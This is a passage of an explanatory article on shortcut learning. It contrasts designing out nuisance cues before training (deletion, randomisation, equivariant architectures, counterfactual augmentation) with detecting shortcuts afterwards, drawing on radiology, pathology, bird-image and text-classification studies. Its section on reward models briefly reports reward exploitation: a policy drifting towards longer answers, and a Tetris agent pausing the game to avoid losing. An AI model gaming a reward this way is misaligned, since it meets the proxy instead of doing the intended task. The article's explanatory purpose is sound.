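# Designing out known nuisance cues before training versus detecting shortcuts afterwards

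## What is a nuisance cue, and what can be done about one?

A machine-learning classifier learns from labelled examples, such as chest X-rays marked as showing pneumonia or not, or photographs marked with the kind of bird they show. It can use any property that goes along with the label in those examples. A *nuisance cue* is a property of the input that may predict the label in the training data but should not decide the answer, such as the background of a photograph or the length of a written reply. The *core feature* is the part of the input that should decide the answer. A nuisance cue becomes a *shortcut* when a trained model relies on it. Broadly, developers can either keep a known cue from influencing the model (designing out), or train first, then look for the shortcuts the model has learned and repair them (post-hoc detection).

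### The hospital X-ray case

A well-documented shortcut comes from radiology. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the Indiana University hospital network. They trained an image classifier on pooled NIH and Mount Sinai images and measured its performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

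Much of the gap comes from how common pneumonia was at each site. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images carried a pneumonia label, against 1.2% at NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the images, gives an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test set. Zech and colleagues also trained a second network to identify the hospital, and it was right on 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field of view, but the network did not need it. When the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, the network could identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from any one of about 36 regions, on average.

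None of this proves that the pneumonia classifier used the hospital as a cue, so the team tested it with cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each training hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied only how the cases were split between the two sites. When both sites had a 5% rate, the AUC was 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 at Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 at Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but they fell at every step as the imbalance grew in either direction, which is hard to explain unless the classifier was using the hospital.

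Researchers often call this kind of failure the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was responding to involuntary changes in the questioner's posture.

Classifiers still run into trouble when they are moved between hospitals, though shortcuts are only part of the reason. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on NIH images and tested them at Stanford and in Hanoi. At Stanford, one network's average AUC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824, but with the decision threshold set at NIH, the share of true oedema cases it flagged fell from 42% to under 1%. In Hanoi the AUC rose, probably because the labels there were cleaner. A change in accuracy at a new site is therefore weak evidence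 about shortcuts until someone has investigated the cause. Often nobody has measured the change. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, could confirm independent external validation in only 173 of 705 studies.

A test at another hospital can also miss a shortcut. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) gives the chest drain as a typical shortcut for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors at other hospitals also insert the drain as treatment, so it shows up there too in patients who already have a diagnosis. As Zech and colleagues pointed out, a model that has learned to spot such treatment may transfer well and still be of little clinical use, because it can miss the untreated patients who need the diagnosis.

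### What average accuracy hides

*In-distribution accuracy* is accuracy on new examples from the same source, in the same mix, as the training data. An ordinary held-out test set measures it. A *distribution shift* is a change in that mix between training and use. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) illustrates the kind of shift that matters here with a small table of label against cue. The label and cue are associated in the training data, and the association reverses at test time.

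Suppose a classifier must tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds in the data appear on water and most landbirds on land. The invented counts below are for a test set of 1,000 photographs with the same mix as the training data.

| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 466 of 475 right (98%) | 2 of 25 right (8%) |
| Landbird | 20 of 25 right (80%) | 462 of 475 right (97%) |

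The classifier gets 950 photographs right, or 95%, but only 8% of waterbirds on land. That 8% is its *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the combination of label and cue where it does worst. A rule that used only the background would also get 950 right, so average accuracy can't be used to distinguish the two. The average also depends on the mix of photographs. If the accuracy in each cell stayed the same, the average would be 71% with 250 photographs in every cell, and 47% if 95% of each kind of bird appeared on the "wrong" background.

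Real models behave this way. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. *Just Train Twice* (2021) reports that 95% of the waterbirds in the training data appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Sagawa and colleagues used *standard training* (empirical risk minimisation), which minimises average error on the training data and does nothing to prevent shortcuts. The network scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% in the worst group. On a dataset of celebrity faces, where the label was hair colour and the cue was gender, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%.

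Worst-group accuracy can only expose shortcuts that somebody has already thought of, because computing it requires a record of the cue for every test example.

### Why training picks up cues

Standard training rewards whatever lowers the average loss, and in the bird example the background alone predicts the right label in 95% of cases. In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network learned location instead of shape, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. Both rules fit the training pictures perfectly, so the network had no way to tell from them which rule the researchers intended.

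When two rules both fit the training data, which one a network learns depends on which is easier for it to learn. Once a simple predictor works, the usual classification loss does little to drive further learning, and the usual training algorithm favours simple functions. Ease also depends on the architecture. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have learned the location shortcut, because it applies the same filters everywhere in the image. A bigger dataset usually doesn't solve the problem. Cows stand on grass in large photo collections too, so a network trained on one may still fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

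Exceptions in the training data may not stop a model from relying on a nuisance cue. In the Waterbirds experiment, the network classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but still misclassified many new images of waterbirds on land. A large network has enough capacity to fit the exceptions without learning a rule that applies to new images.

Still, a cue that predicts the label does not always become a shortcut. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) give the example of the word "never" in MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The word is associated with contradiction in the data (odds ratio 2.86), but this does not show whether a given model uses it. To find out, they had a language model rewrite examples to remove a suspected cue while keeping the meaning,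 and measured how far the classifier's prediction moved. They confirmed that one model, BERT, relied on nine of ten suspected cues and another, RoBERTa, on six, although both had learned from the same data. On a sentiment task, they found cues that correlated with the label but no reliance on them.

### Counterfactual invariance

The rewriting test rests on an idea that Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, made precise. Write x(z) for the input as it would have been if the cue had taken the value z, with all else left alone. A model f is *counterfactually invariant* to the cue if

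f(x(z)) = f(x(z′))

for any two values z and z′ of the cue. For the bird classifier, z could be a water background and z′ a land background: the same bird in the same pose must get the same output on both.

The equation asks for less than a good model, since a model that gives every input the same answer satisfies it. It is also impossible to check directly on ordinary data, because each patient has an X-ray from one hospital and nobody has the matching image from the other. Edited examples can stand in for the missing twin, and they are only as good as the edits. Without edits, a developer can test for a statistical trace of invariance, and Veitch and colleagues show that the right trace depends on what causes what:

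- If the label shapes the input, as the species of a bird shapes its photograph, then among examples with the same label the model's outputs must have the same distribution for every value of the cue. The invented classifier above fails immediately, since it recognises 98% of waterbirds on water and 8% on land.
- If the input shapes the label, as when readers vote on whether a product review was helpful, the outputs must have the same distribution for every value of the cue across all examples, whatever their label. This holds when cue and label may share a common cause but the sample has not been selected in a way that depends on both.

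The two conditions generally conflict. Enforcing the wrong one may leave the shortcut in place or discard useful information. Even the right one is necessary but not sufficient for invariance.

No formula determines which properties are nuisance cues. Veitch and colleagues leave that to the analyst and the intended use. Some cases are hard to decide. For example, a very enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which really is more helpful, but a model that is invariant to enthusiasm can't use that extra detail either.

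### Two strategies and what each presupposes

Designing out a nuisance cue means changing the inputs, training data, training objective or architecture so that the model does not come to depend on it. Someone has to identify the cue and have a way to mask, edit or balance it. In the pneumonia study, for example, balancing the cohorts gave both hospitals the same rate of disease, so knowing the hospital no longer helped the model, and the gap between the training hospitals and Indiana nearly disappeared. This required only a record of where each image came from. Hiding the hospital in the image itself would have been much harder. Cropping out the metal token would have achieved little, because many other regions of the image also revealed the hospital.

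The *coverage* of such measures is the set of cues they neutralise, and it is easy to overestimate. Within Mount Sinai alone, a network could tell emergency-department X-rays from inpatient ones without error, and pneumonia was less common in the emergency department (32.8% against 41.1%). Zech and colleagues learned only after looking through the images by hand that the two departments used scanners from different makers and that one stored its images with inverted colours. A developer building a model for that hospital would have had little reason to list department as a cue beforehand.

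Post-hoc detection requires a trained model, a source of suspected shortcuts and a way to test them, but not a list of nuisance cues in advance. An ordinary test set is inadequate because the shortcut and the intended rule mostly produce the same predictions on in-distribution data. The tester needs examples in which the cue does not match the label, either collected elsewhere or made by editing. Someone must then repair the model to remove any confirmed shortcut, after the resources for the first training run have already been spent.

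The two strategies overlap in practice, since developers who detect a shortcut in one model can add it to the list of cues to design out before training the next.

### Reward models and preference pairs

So far each example has had a label that is right or wrong. Much of the training of language models uses a softer kind of label. Developers want good answers, and nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so they collect *preference pairs*: two answers to the same prompt, with a record of which one a person (or another AI system) preferred. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard next step. A *reward model*, typically a language model with an added layer that outputs a single number, learns to give each answer a score r such that

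P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance. Training minimises −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the recorded pairs, which pushes the score of the preferred answer above that of the other. The probabilities and the loss depend only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score does not affect them.

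The formula has no term for why people preferred an answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a reward model "a proxy trained from comparisons", and the model's score reflects whatever aspects of the answers the annotators were using. Suppose annotators pick the longer of two otherwise equal answers 62% of the time. The loss is then lowest when the longer answer scores about half a point higher. That half-point is a shortcut if length should not have counted, which is less clear than whether a beach should count in recognising a cow.

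Developers then use the score to train a second model. The *policy* is the language model that they train to produce answers with high reward. It writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise

average r − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model).

The KL term measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and a larger β keeps them closer. A bird classifier with a shortcut makes mistakes on the photographs it is given, but it doesn't affect which photographs those are. A policy, however, produces the answers that the reward model scores. If length adds half a point to the score, training pushes the policy towards longer answers, and its answers become less like those the reward model was trained on. Geirhos and colleagues also count exploiting a flawed reward as shortcut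 learning, and give the example of an algorithm that was meant to learn Tetris but learned to pause the game to avoid losing.

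## How can changes to the input or the architecture hide a cue?

Developers can design out a nuisance cue most directly by deleting it from every input, varying it at random during training so that it becomes useless to the model, or building a network whose output can't depend on it.

### Deleting the cue

Deletion puts a fixed function n between the raw input and the model, so the model computes f(n(x)) instead of f(x). The function might crop a photograph to the bird, mask the corner of an X-ray where a hospital places its marker, or put a text into lower case. If n gives the same result for every value of the cue, so that

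n(x(z)) = n(x(z′)) for any z and z′,

then f(n(x)) is counterfactually invariant whatever f is, even before training. Lowercasing meets this condition exactly for capitalisation. "Great Film" and "great film" become the same string, and no network can tell them apart afterwards. (The same goes for "US" and "us", which matters for some tasks.)

Normalisation is a milder version in which n sets the property to one standard value, such as a common loudness for recordings or a common colour scale for images, rather than removing it. The developer has to apply n in use as well as in training, including to inputs from sources that nobody considered when writing n. If n handles a new source badly, the model receives inputs unlike any in its training data.

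### Randomising the cue

Randomisation leaves the cue visible but breaks its link with the label. Each time the training algorithm draws an example, a program gives the cue a new random value and keeps the label. If the program randomises the tint of every bird photograph, tint no longer predicts the species, and relying on it no longer lowers the loss. Editing individual examples does the same for cues that no simple program can vary.

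The method adds no work once the model is in use, but it gives a weaker guarantee than deletion. The network can still detect the tint, and it was trained to ignore only the values that the random draws covered.

### Building a network that cannot respond

Some cues correspond to a *group* of transformations: a set in which doing one after another gives a third member of the set, and every member has an inverse. Quarter turns of an image are an example. Tissue on a microscope slide has no right way up, so a tumour classifier should give the same answer at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Take any network f and average it over the group G, which has |G| members:

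F(x) = (1/|G|) × Σ f(g·x), summing over every g in G.

Suppose f gives an image tumour scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3 in its four orientations. Their average, F, is 0.6. If a technician loads the slide a quarter turn round, f scores the same four images in a different order, giving 0.5, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, and F is still 0.6. This holds for any weights and any image, including images unlike the training data, but not for a turn of 45 degrees, which is not in the group. Averaging takes four runs of the network instead of one, and for a large group the full average becomes impractical.

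Weight sharing builds the symmetry into a single network. A convolutional network, for example, applies the same filters at every position, which would have kept it from learning the location of the stars and moons. When an object moves, the pattern of responses moves with it. Averaging the responses over all positions then gives an output that doesn't depend on where the object was, apart from effects at the image border. For quarter turns, a layer can apply each filter in four orientations. Such layers are *equivariant*, meaning that transforming the input transforms the output in the same way: f(g·x) = g·f(x). Invariance is the special case in which the output doesn't change.

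### Does built-in symmetry pay at scale?

Large networks might learn a symmetry from data, which would make the special architecture unnecessary. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does equivariance matter at scale?* on the task of predicting the next positions of simulated rigid objects that fall and collide. They compared a standard transformer, the architecture behind most language models, with one that is equivariant to rotations, translations and reflections.

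At every training budget from 10^16 to 10^19 arithmetic operations, the equivariant network had about half the error of the standard transformer. The fitted curves imply that at 10^18 operations, the standard transformer would need roughly 12 times as much computation to match that error. But two models with the same operation count could differ tenfold in training time, and the software for the equivariant network used the hardware less efficiently, so much of its advantage could disappear when training is measured in hours.

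The equivariant network outperformed the standard transformer by a wider margin when training data were scarce. Applying random rotations and other symmetry transformations to the training scenes made the transformer just as data-efficient, provided it made thousands of passes over the data. When it trained on each scene only once, this randomisation made no difference and the equivariant network still performed better.

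This is one benchmark, and its largest compute budget was about a millionth of what the biggest language models used in 2024. Brehmer and colleagues also note that the developers of AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, found no benefit from equivariance and trained an ordinary network on randomised data instead. Building in a symmetry seems most justified when the symmetry is exact and either data are scarce or the developer needs a guarantee that the model respects it.

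### Stained tissue: normalise or randomise?

Stain colour in pathology is a good case for comparing deletion with randomisation, because the cue is well known in the field. Laboratories stain thin slices of tissue with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. The shades depend on the laboratory's procedure, so colour can help a model identify the hospital and, from that, the likely diagnosis, as in the chest X-ray case.

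Tellez, Litjens and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the effects of data augmentation and stain color normalization*, trained 760 networks on slides from one Dutch hospital and tested them on slides with different staining, mostly from other laboratories. The four tasks included finding metastases in lymph nodes. The methods work as follows:

- *Stain normalisation* maps the colours of every image, in training and in use, to one template. A classical version estimates the colour of each dye in the image and rescales it to the standard.
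- *Stain augmentation* separates a training image into its haematoxylin and eosin parts, changes the strength of each by a small random amount, and recombines them. In the "light" setting the change is at most 5%. For this to work, the resulting range of colours has to include those of the laboratories where the model will run.

Of 38 combinations of augmentation and normalisation, light stain augmentation without normalisation came first, with an average rank of 1.2 across nine external test sets. Flips and rotations alone, with no treatment of colour, came last, with an average rank of 37.6. On lymph-node slides from Utrecht, the best combination had an average AUC of 0.97 and the worst had 0.41, which is worse than guessing.

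Every combination that used normalisation without colour augmentation ranked below simply converting the slides to greyscale and varying brightness and contrast. A plausible explanation is that normalisation has to be accurate on each new slide, whereas augmentation trains the classifier to tolerate a range of errors. Normalising a single slide also took between 22 minutes and more than three and a half hours.

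Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, found a large gain from the same kind of stain augmentation. On lymph-node slides from a hospital outside the training set, accuracy was 90.5% with the augmentation and 75.3% with the best alternative they tried. When they started from CLIP, a large network pre-trained on images and captions, the augmentation raised accuracy only from 96.0% to 97.1%.

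### Leakage through other features

A model can recover a deleted cue from features correlated with it, which is known as *leakage*. Laboratories, for example, differ in how thickly they cut tissue and in their scanners' optics, resolution and image compression, so a model may still be able to tell which hospital an image came from. Better accuracy at a new hospital doesn't show that this cue is hidden.

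Removing one cue may achieve little if another cue also identifies the hospital. In an invented example, two hospitals contribute equal numbers of slides, and 90% of slides from hospital A show a tumour, against 10% from hospital B. A model that recognises the hospital by colour and predicts a tumour for every hospital A slide and none for hospital B is right 90% of the time. Normalisation removes the colour differences, but image sharpness still identifies the hospital correctly for 90% of slides, with or without a tumour. Guessing from sharpness is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, so the shortcut keeps most of its advantage over chance.

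In *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024) tested how well stain normalisation hides the source of real slides. A pathology foundation model is a large network, trained on many unlabelled slides, that turns a patch of tissue into a list of numbers, called features, on which others can build classifiers. The team normalised the stain with two standard methods, computed the features, and trained a linear classifier to identify the source of each patch. For most models, the classifier was still right more than 80% of the time with five sources and more than 97% with two. Classifiers that relied on distances between features lost more accuracy than the linear one. Normalisation had apparently weakened the strongest signs of the source but left subtler ones intact.

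The same team then tested whether the trace reduces the accuracy of tumour classifiers. They trained classifiers on patches from two hospitals and tested them on tumour patches from one and normal patches from the other. With balanced training data, accuracy was above 90%. When the training data paired hospital and diagnosis the opposite way from the test data, accuracy fell below 50%, and for some models below 20%. Normalisation helped, but accuracy stayed below chance. This training set was extreme because hospital and diagnosis coincided perfectly, but accuracy had already dropped noticeably when five in six patches followed the pattern.

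### Do current pathology models still encode the hospital?

Pathology foundation models often encode the medical centre a patch came from more clearly than the disease. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten models on 2,000 patches covering five cancer types and five medical centres. Using features from one model, Phikon-v2, a linear classifier identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83.0%. They also examined the errors of a classifier that labels a patch by its nearest neighbours in feature space. For Phikon-v2, the closest neighbours with the wrong label came from the patch's own centre more than 95% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance.

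In *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) found robustness deficits in all 20 models they tested. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, reports 88–98% accuracy in identifying the hospital. Pre-training is part of the cause because it rewards a model for capturing any difference between images, biological or technical.

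Their benchmark, PathoROB, includes a robustness index based on nearest neighbours:

index = SO / (SO + OS),

where SO counts neighbours with the same tissue class from another centre, and OS counts neighbours with another class from the same centre. An index of 1 would mean that class always wins over centre. As *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises the results, the models ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and stain normalisation combined with a statistical correction of the features still left drops in accuracy between centres.

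A model can encode which hospital the data came from without relying on it. In the 2024 experiments, newer models encoded the hospital more strongly but handled moderately unbalanced data slightly better. A classifier later trained on an unbalanced set of patients could still use that information.

Most hospitals can't fix this by retraining. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* points out that normalisation and augmentation methods mostly assume that users train the feature extractor themselves, but training UNI, a leading model, took more than 100,000 slides and 32 graphics processors. Recent work therefore adapts finished models. In *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation*, Zhang, Hoadley and colleagues (2026) use a drastic form of deletion in which they convert each patch into a text description and compute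 the features from that.

Others add a short round of training. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) uses images of the same tissue under 13 staining protocols and seven scanners. Given a patch with one stain and scanner, the model is trained to find the same spot among 900 patches with a different combination. All 900 candidates share a stain and a scanner, so neither helps to identify the match. The number of weights trained is less than 5% of the number in the model. The method raised the robustness index of all seven models tested, from 0.47–0.86 to 0.84–0.91, while average nearest-neighbour accuracy on tissue class barely changed. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), from the company Waiv, reports a similar average rise across ten models, from 0.72 to 0.87.

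These are large improvements, but they may overstate how well the hospital is hidden. The seven-model test used the same index to choose when to stop training and to report the results. The index also depends on distances between features. In 2024, stain normalisation impaired distance-based classifiers most, while a linear classifier could still identify the hospital. A linear classifier might therefore still identify it even when the index is 0.9.

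### Traces of the camera

Unlike staining, the marks that JPEG compression, resizing and the camera leave in a photograph's pixels are hard for people to see. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studied these marks as cues. Its premise was that photographs of different subjects tend to be taken and processed differently. Football pictures, for instance, tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

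To test whether associations between JPEG settings and object classes create shortcuts, researchers recompressed ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, with 22 different JPEG settings. They assigned each class a setting and varied the probability that an image received its class's setting instead of a random one. The stronger the association, the more accurately a linear classifier could read the JPEG setting from the trained network's features. With strong associations, the network also recognised fewer objects in ordinary test photographs. Its features also encoded resizing, camera make and aperture better, although the researchers had not tied these to the classes. The network seems to have learned to pick up low-level traces in general.

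They found a similar pattern for camera settings in networks trained on captioned web photographs. Across three sets of 6.4 million images, the networks recognised objects best when the association between camera settings and subject was weakest.

The team then tried to hide the traces by randomisation. During training on the original ImageNet they added random colour changes, greyscale conversion and blur:

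| | Usual training | With added randomisation | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG setting identified | 37.3% | 30.7% | 16.7% |
| Resizing identified | 63.4% | 53.1% | 33.3% |
| Camera make identified | 23.8% | 21.4% | 11.1% |
| Effect of JPEG setting on object recognition | 2.7 points | 1.4 points | – |
| Effect of resizing on object recognition | 4.2 points | 1.8 points | – |
| Object recognised | 78.2% | 77.3% | 0.1% |

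The two "effect" rows measure reliance as the gap in accuracy between a test where a photograph shares its processing with pictures of the same class and one where it shares its processing with pictures of other classes. Randomisation roughly halved this reliance, although the traces remained easy to read. It lowered accuracy by 0.9 points but raised accuracy on sketches of the same objects from 26.4% to 30.0%.

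Standardising the processing did not fully hide the cue in one study. Stojnić and colleagues trained a network on synthetic images that were all compressed with the same settings, so that the compression could not predict the class. A classifier using the network's features could still identify a test image's JPEG setting 29.9% of the time and its resizing 61.6% of the time. They suggest that the image generator had reproduced processing traces from the photographs it was trained on, along with the association between those traces and the subject.

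### When does hiding a cue give a guarantee?

Deletion and averaging guarantee invariance to a cue only if the developer can specify exactly how changing the cue changes the input. They are useful only if that change also leaves the core feature intact. Quarter turns of a tissue image meet both requirements. A change of hospital fails the first, because nobody can specify everything that another laboratory would have done to the same tissue. Patient sex, which Müller and Berens treat as the nuisance cue when detecting fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, also fails the first, because no crop or filter produces the X-ray that the same patient would have had with the other sex. Half turns of handwritten digits fail the second, because a network that ignores them can't distinguish a 6 from a 9.

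Randomisation gives no exact guarantee, but it also depends on separating the cue from useful information. Gao and colleagues analysed this in a linear model where some features vary from hospital to hospital. A few of these help to predict the label everywhere, and the rest are nuisance cues that happen to line up with the label in a small sample of hospitals. Let K be the extra error, at new hospitals, of a model that ignores every feature that varies by hospital. With D training hospitals and p such features, they proved the following:

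- Without randomisation, the expected extra error is at least K(1 − D/p) whenever D is smaller than p. In their simulations p was 505, so even 50 hospitals leave at least 90% of K, however many slides each one supplies.
- If the developer randomises all p features, the expected extra error is exactly K, and more hospitals don't reduce it.
- If the developer randomises only the nuisance cues, the expected extra error shrinks roughly as (log D)/D, once D is large enough compared with the number of useful features (5 in the simulations).

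The same problem comes up with wildlife cameras. The exact arrangement of trees behind an animal is a nuisance cue, but the habitat is informative, because African elephants don't live in Guatemala. Gao and colleagues pasted animals onto new backgrounds and scored the classifier on unseen cameras by macro F1, which balances missed animals against false alarms and weights every species equally. The score was 30.2 without pasting, 34.7 with backgrounds from any camera, and 36.5 with backgrounds only from cameras that had photographed the same species. Randomising too much did less harm than the linear model would suggest, since using backgrounds from any camera was still better than not pasting at all.

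## How does training on edited examples teach a model to ignore a cue?

A simple program can change the tint of a photograph, but not the genre of a film review or whether the review is positive. To make those harder changes, developers use *counterfactual augmentation*. They have a person or another model edit individual training examples, then add the edited copies to the training data.

### Two ways to edit a film review

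Suppose a classifier must tell positive film reviews from negative ones. In the training data, reviews of horror films are mostly negative and reviews of romantic films mostly positive, so genre is a nuisance cue. One review, from Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, complains of "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and gives 3 stars out of 10. An editor could change it in two ways:

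- **Change the cue and keep the label.** "Sports movie" becomes "romantic movie", and the review is still negative.
- **Change the core feature and flip the label.** "Worst" becomes "wildest", 3 stars become 8, and the review is now positive. It is still about a sports movie. (This is the edit that a worker in the study actually made.)

Editing reviews to swap the genre or flip the sentiment can break the link between genre and label. Suppose a training set has 100 horror reviews, 80 of them negative, and 100 romance reviews, 80 of them positive. If an editor adds a copy of every review with the genre swapped, the set will have 100 negative and 100 positive horror reviews. Adding a copy of every review with the sentiment flipped instead gives the same counts.

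Swapping the genre requires someone to have identified genre as a cue, and it neutralises only genre. Flipping the sentiment requires knowing only what makes a review positive. It also balances every unedited word between the two labels, including cues that nobody has thought of. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) describes cue edits as a remedy for models that react to irrelevant changes, and label-flipping edits as a remedy for models that fail to react to relevant ones.

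The same choice exists for images. In *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021) used boxes that people had drawn around the object. They altered the inside of the box so that the label no longer applied, or the outside so that it still did.

### What human editors achieved

Kaushik and colleagues tested label-flipping edits on reviews from the film site IMDb. They paid online workers $0.65 per review to reverse the sentiment while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes, which took about five minutes each. The training set had 1,707 original reviews and one edited copy of each. For comparison, they trained the same classifiers on an equal number of unedited reviews:

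| Classifier and training data | Original reviews | Edited reviews | Amazon product reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, originals only | 85.1% | 54.3% | 74.7% |
| Linear, half edited | 83.7% | 87.3% | 77.1% |
| BERT, originals only | 90.2% | 86.1% | 80.0% |
| BERT, half edited | 88.5% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

The linear classifier trained on the original reviews scored close to chance on the edited ones. Its strongest signals included "horror" for negative and "romantic" for positive. Workers never edited those words, and the words stopped predicting sentiment once the edited copies were in the training data.

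The scores on edited reviews probably overstate the benefit. The test edits came from the same pool of workers as the training edits, and BERT could tell an edited review from an original 77.3% of the time, so a classifier could have learned something about the editing style. The Amazon reviews are a better test, and four of the five classifiers improved on them. All five improved on Twitter posts and Yelp reviews.

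### When the edits are too narrow

There are many ways to reverse a review. When two workers edited the same one, the positions they changed overlapped by only about 25%. If most editors make the same few kinds of change, the features they leave alone cause a problem that Joshi and He identified.

Joshi and He studied sentence pairs labelled, as in MNLI, by whether the second sentence follows from the first. For example, if the first sentence describes a lady next to her two children, who are eating a pizza, it follows that the two children are eating something. An editor can make the second sentence false by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If editors always change the verb, number words end up equally common under both labels, just like a nuisance cue, and a model learns to ignore them. Joshi and He showed that, in a linear model, the weight on every unedited core feature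 falls to zero. If the edits cover too little of what determines the label, the model does worse than it would have without the edits.

Real edits had the same effect. Joshi and He trained RoBERTa on 700 sentence pairs and 700 edited copies, using one type of edit at a time, and compared it with training on 1,400 ordinary pairs. The model trained only on edits that inserted words had 79.3% accuracy on new edits of that type, compared with 74.9% for ordinary training. The same model had 55.0% accuracy on edits that changed a negation, compared with 69.3% for ordinary training. Accuracy on MNLI rose when they mixed in more types of edit while keeping the total at 1,400 pairs.

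The edits also strengthened an existing cue, the association between negation words such as "not" and contradiction, probably because adding a negation is an easy way to create a contradiction. On MNLI pairs that contained a negation word but were not contradictions, accuracy was 55.7% after training on the edited data and 63.3% after training on the same amount of ordinary data.

Label-flipping edits can cover cues that nobody has named, but only if the edits are varied. To add variety, *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to make larger changes to reviews. In some settings, these looser rewrites improved sentiment classifiers more than hand-made minimal edits did.

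Stronger models may also need such edits less. In Joshi and He's experiments, training on the edited pairs left BERT's accuracy on MNLI about the same (60.2% against 59.7%) and lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%. RoBERTa was pretrained on more text than BERT and may already have learned much of what the edits could teach. Both models are small by current standards.

### Penalising different outputs on a pair

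Plain augmentation treats an example and its edited copy as two unrelated examples. A classifier could give the original review a 90% chance of being negative and the copy with a new genre 60%. Both answers are right, but genre still matters a great deal. A *consistency term* penalises the difference directly. For an example x with label y and a copy x′ in which only the cue has changed, training minimises

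loss(f(x), y) + loss(f(x′), y) + μ × D(f(x), f(x′)),

where D measures how far apart the two outputs are and μ sets the strength of the penalty. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, uses the KL divergence for D. For outputs of 90% and 60% it is about 0.23, and for equal outputs it is zero. The term pushes the model towards the equation that defines counterfactual invariance, at least on the pairs the developer has. It doesn't use the label, so unlabelled pairs work too. The term only makes sense for cue edits, since a label-flipping edit should change the output.

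Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, compared pairing with plain augmentation on Waterbirds. They used an image generator to give each training photograph four new backgrounds. They first trained the network to produce similar features for the same bird on different backgrounds, then trained it to classify, giving extra weight to whichever combination of bird and background had the highest loss. Worst-group accuracy was 92.5%, compared with 89.6% when they skipped the feature training and only added the generated images.

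That supports pairing, but the generated images added little on this dataset, where the extra weighting alone gave 91.6%. On MetaShift, another photograph benchmark, the full method gave 81.7%, compared with 67.1% for weighting alone.

### Learning from imperfect pairs

Real pairs rarely differ in the cue alone. Two photographs of a bird on different backgrounds may also differ in pose or lighting. Bai, Currie and colleagues (2025), in *GRIT*, worked out what this does to a consistency term when a linear classifier with weights w sits on top of a fixed network. If δ is the difference between the network's features for the two members of a pair, a common penalty is

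λ × average of (w·δ)² over the pairs.

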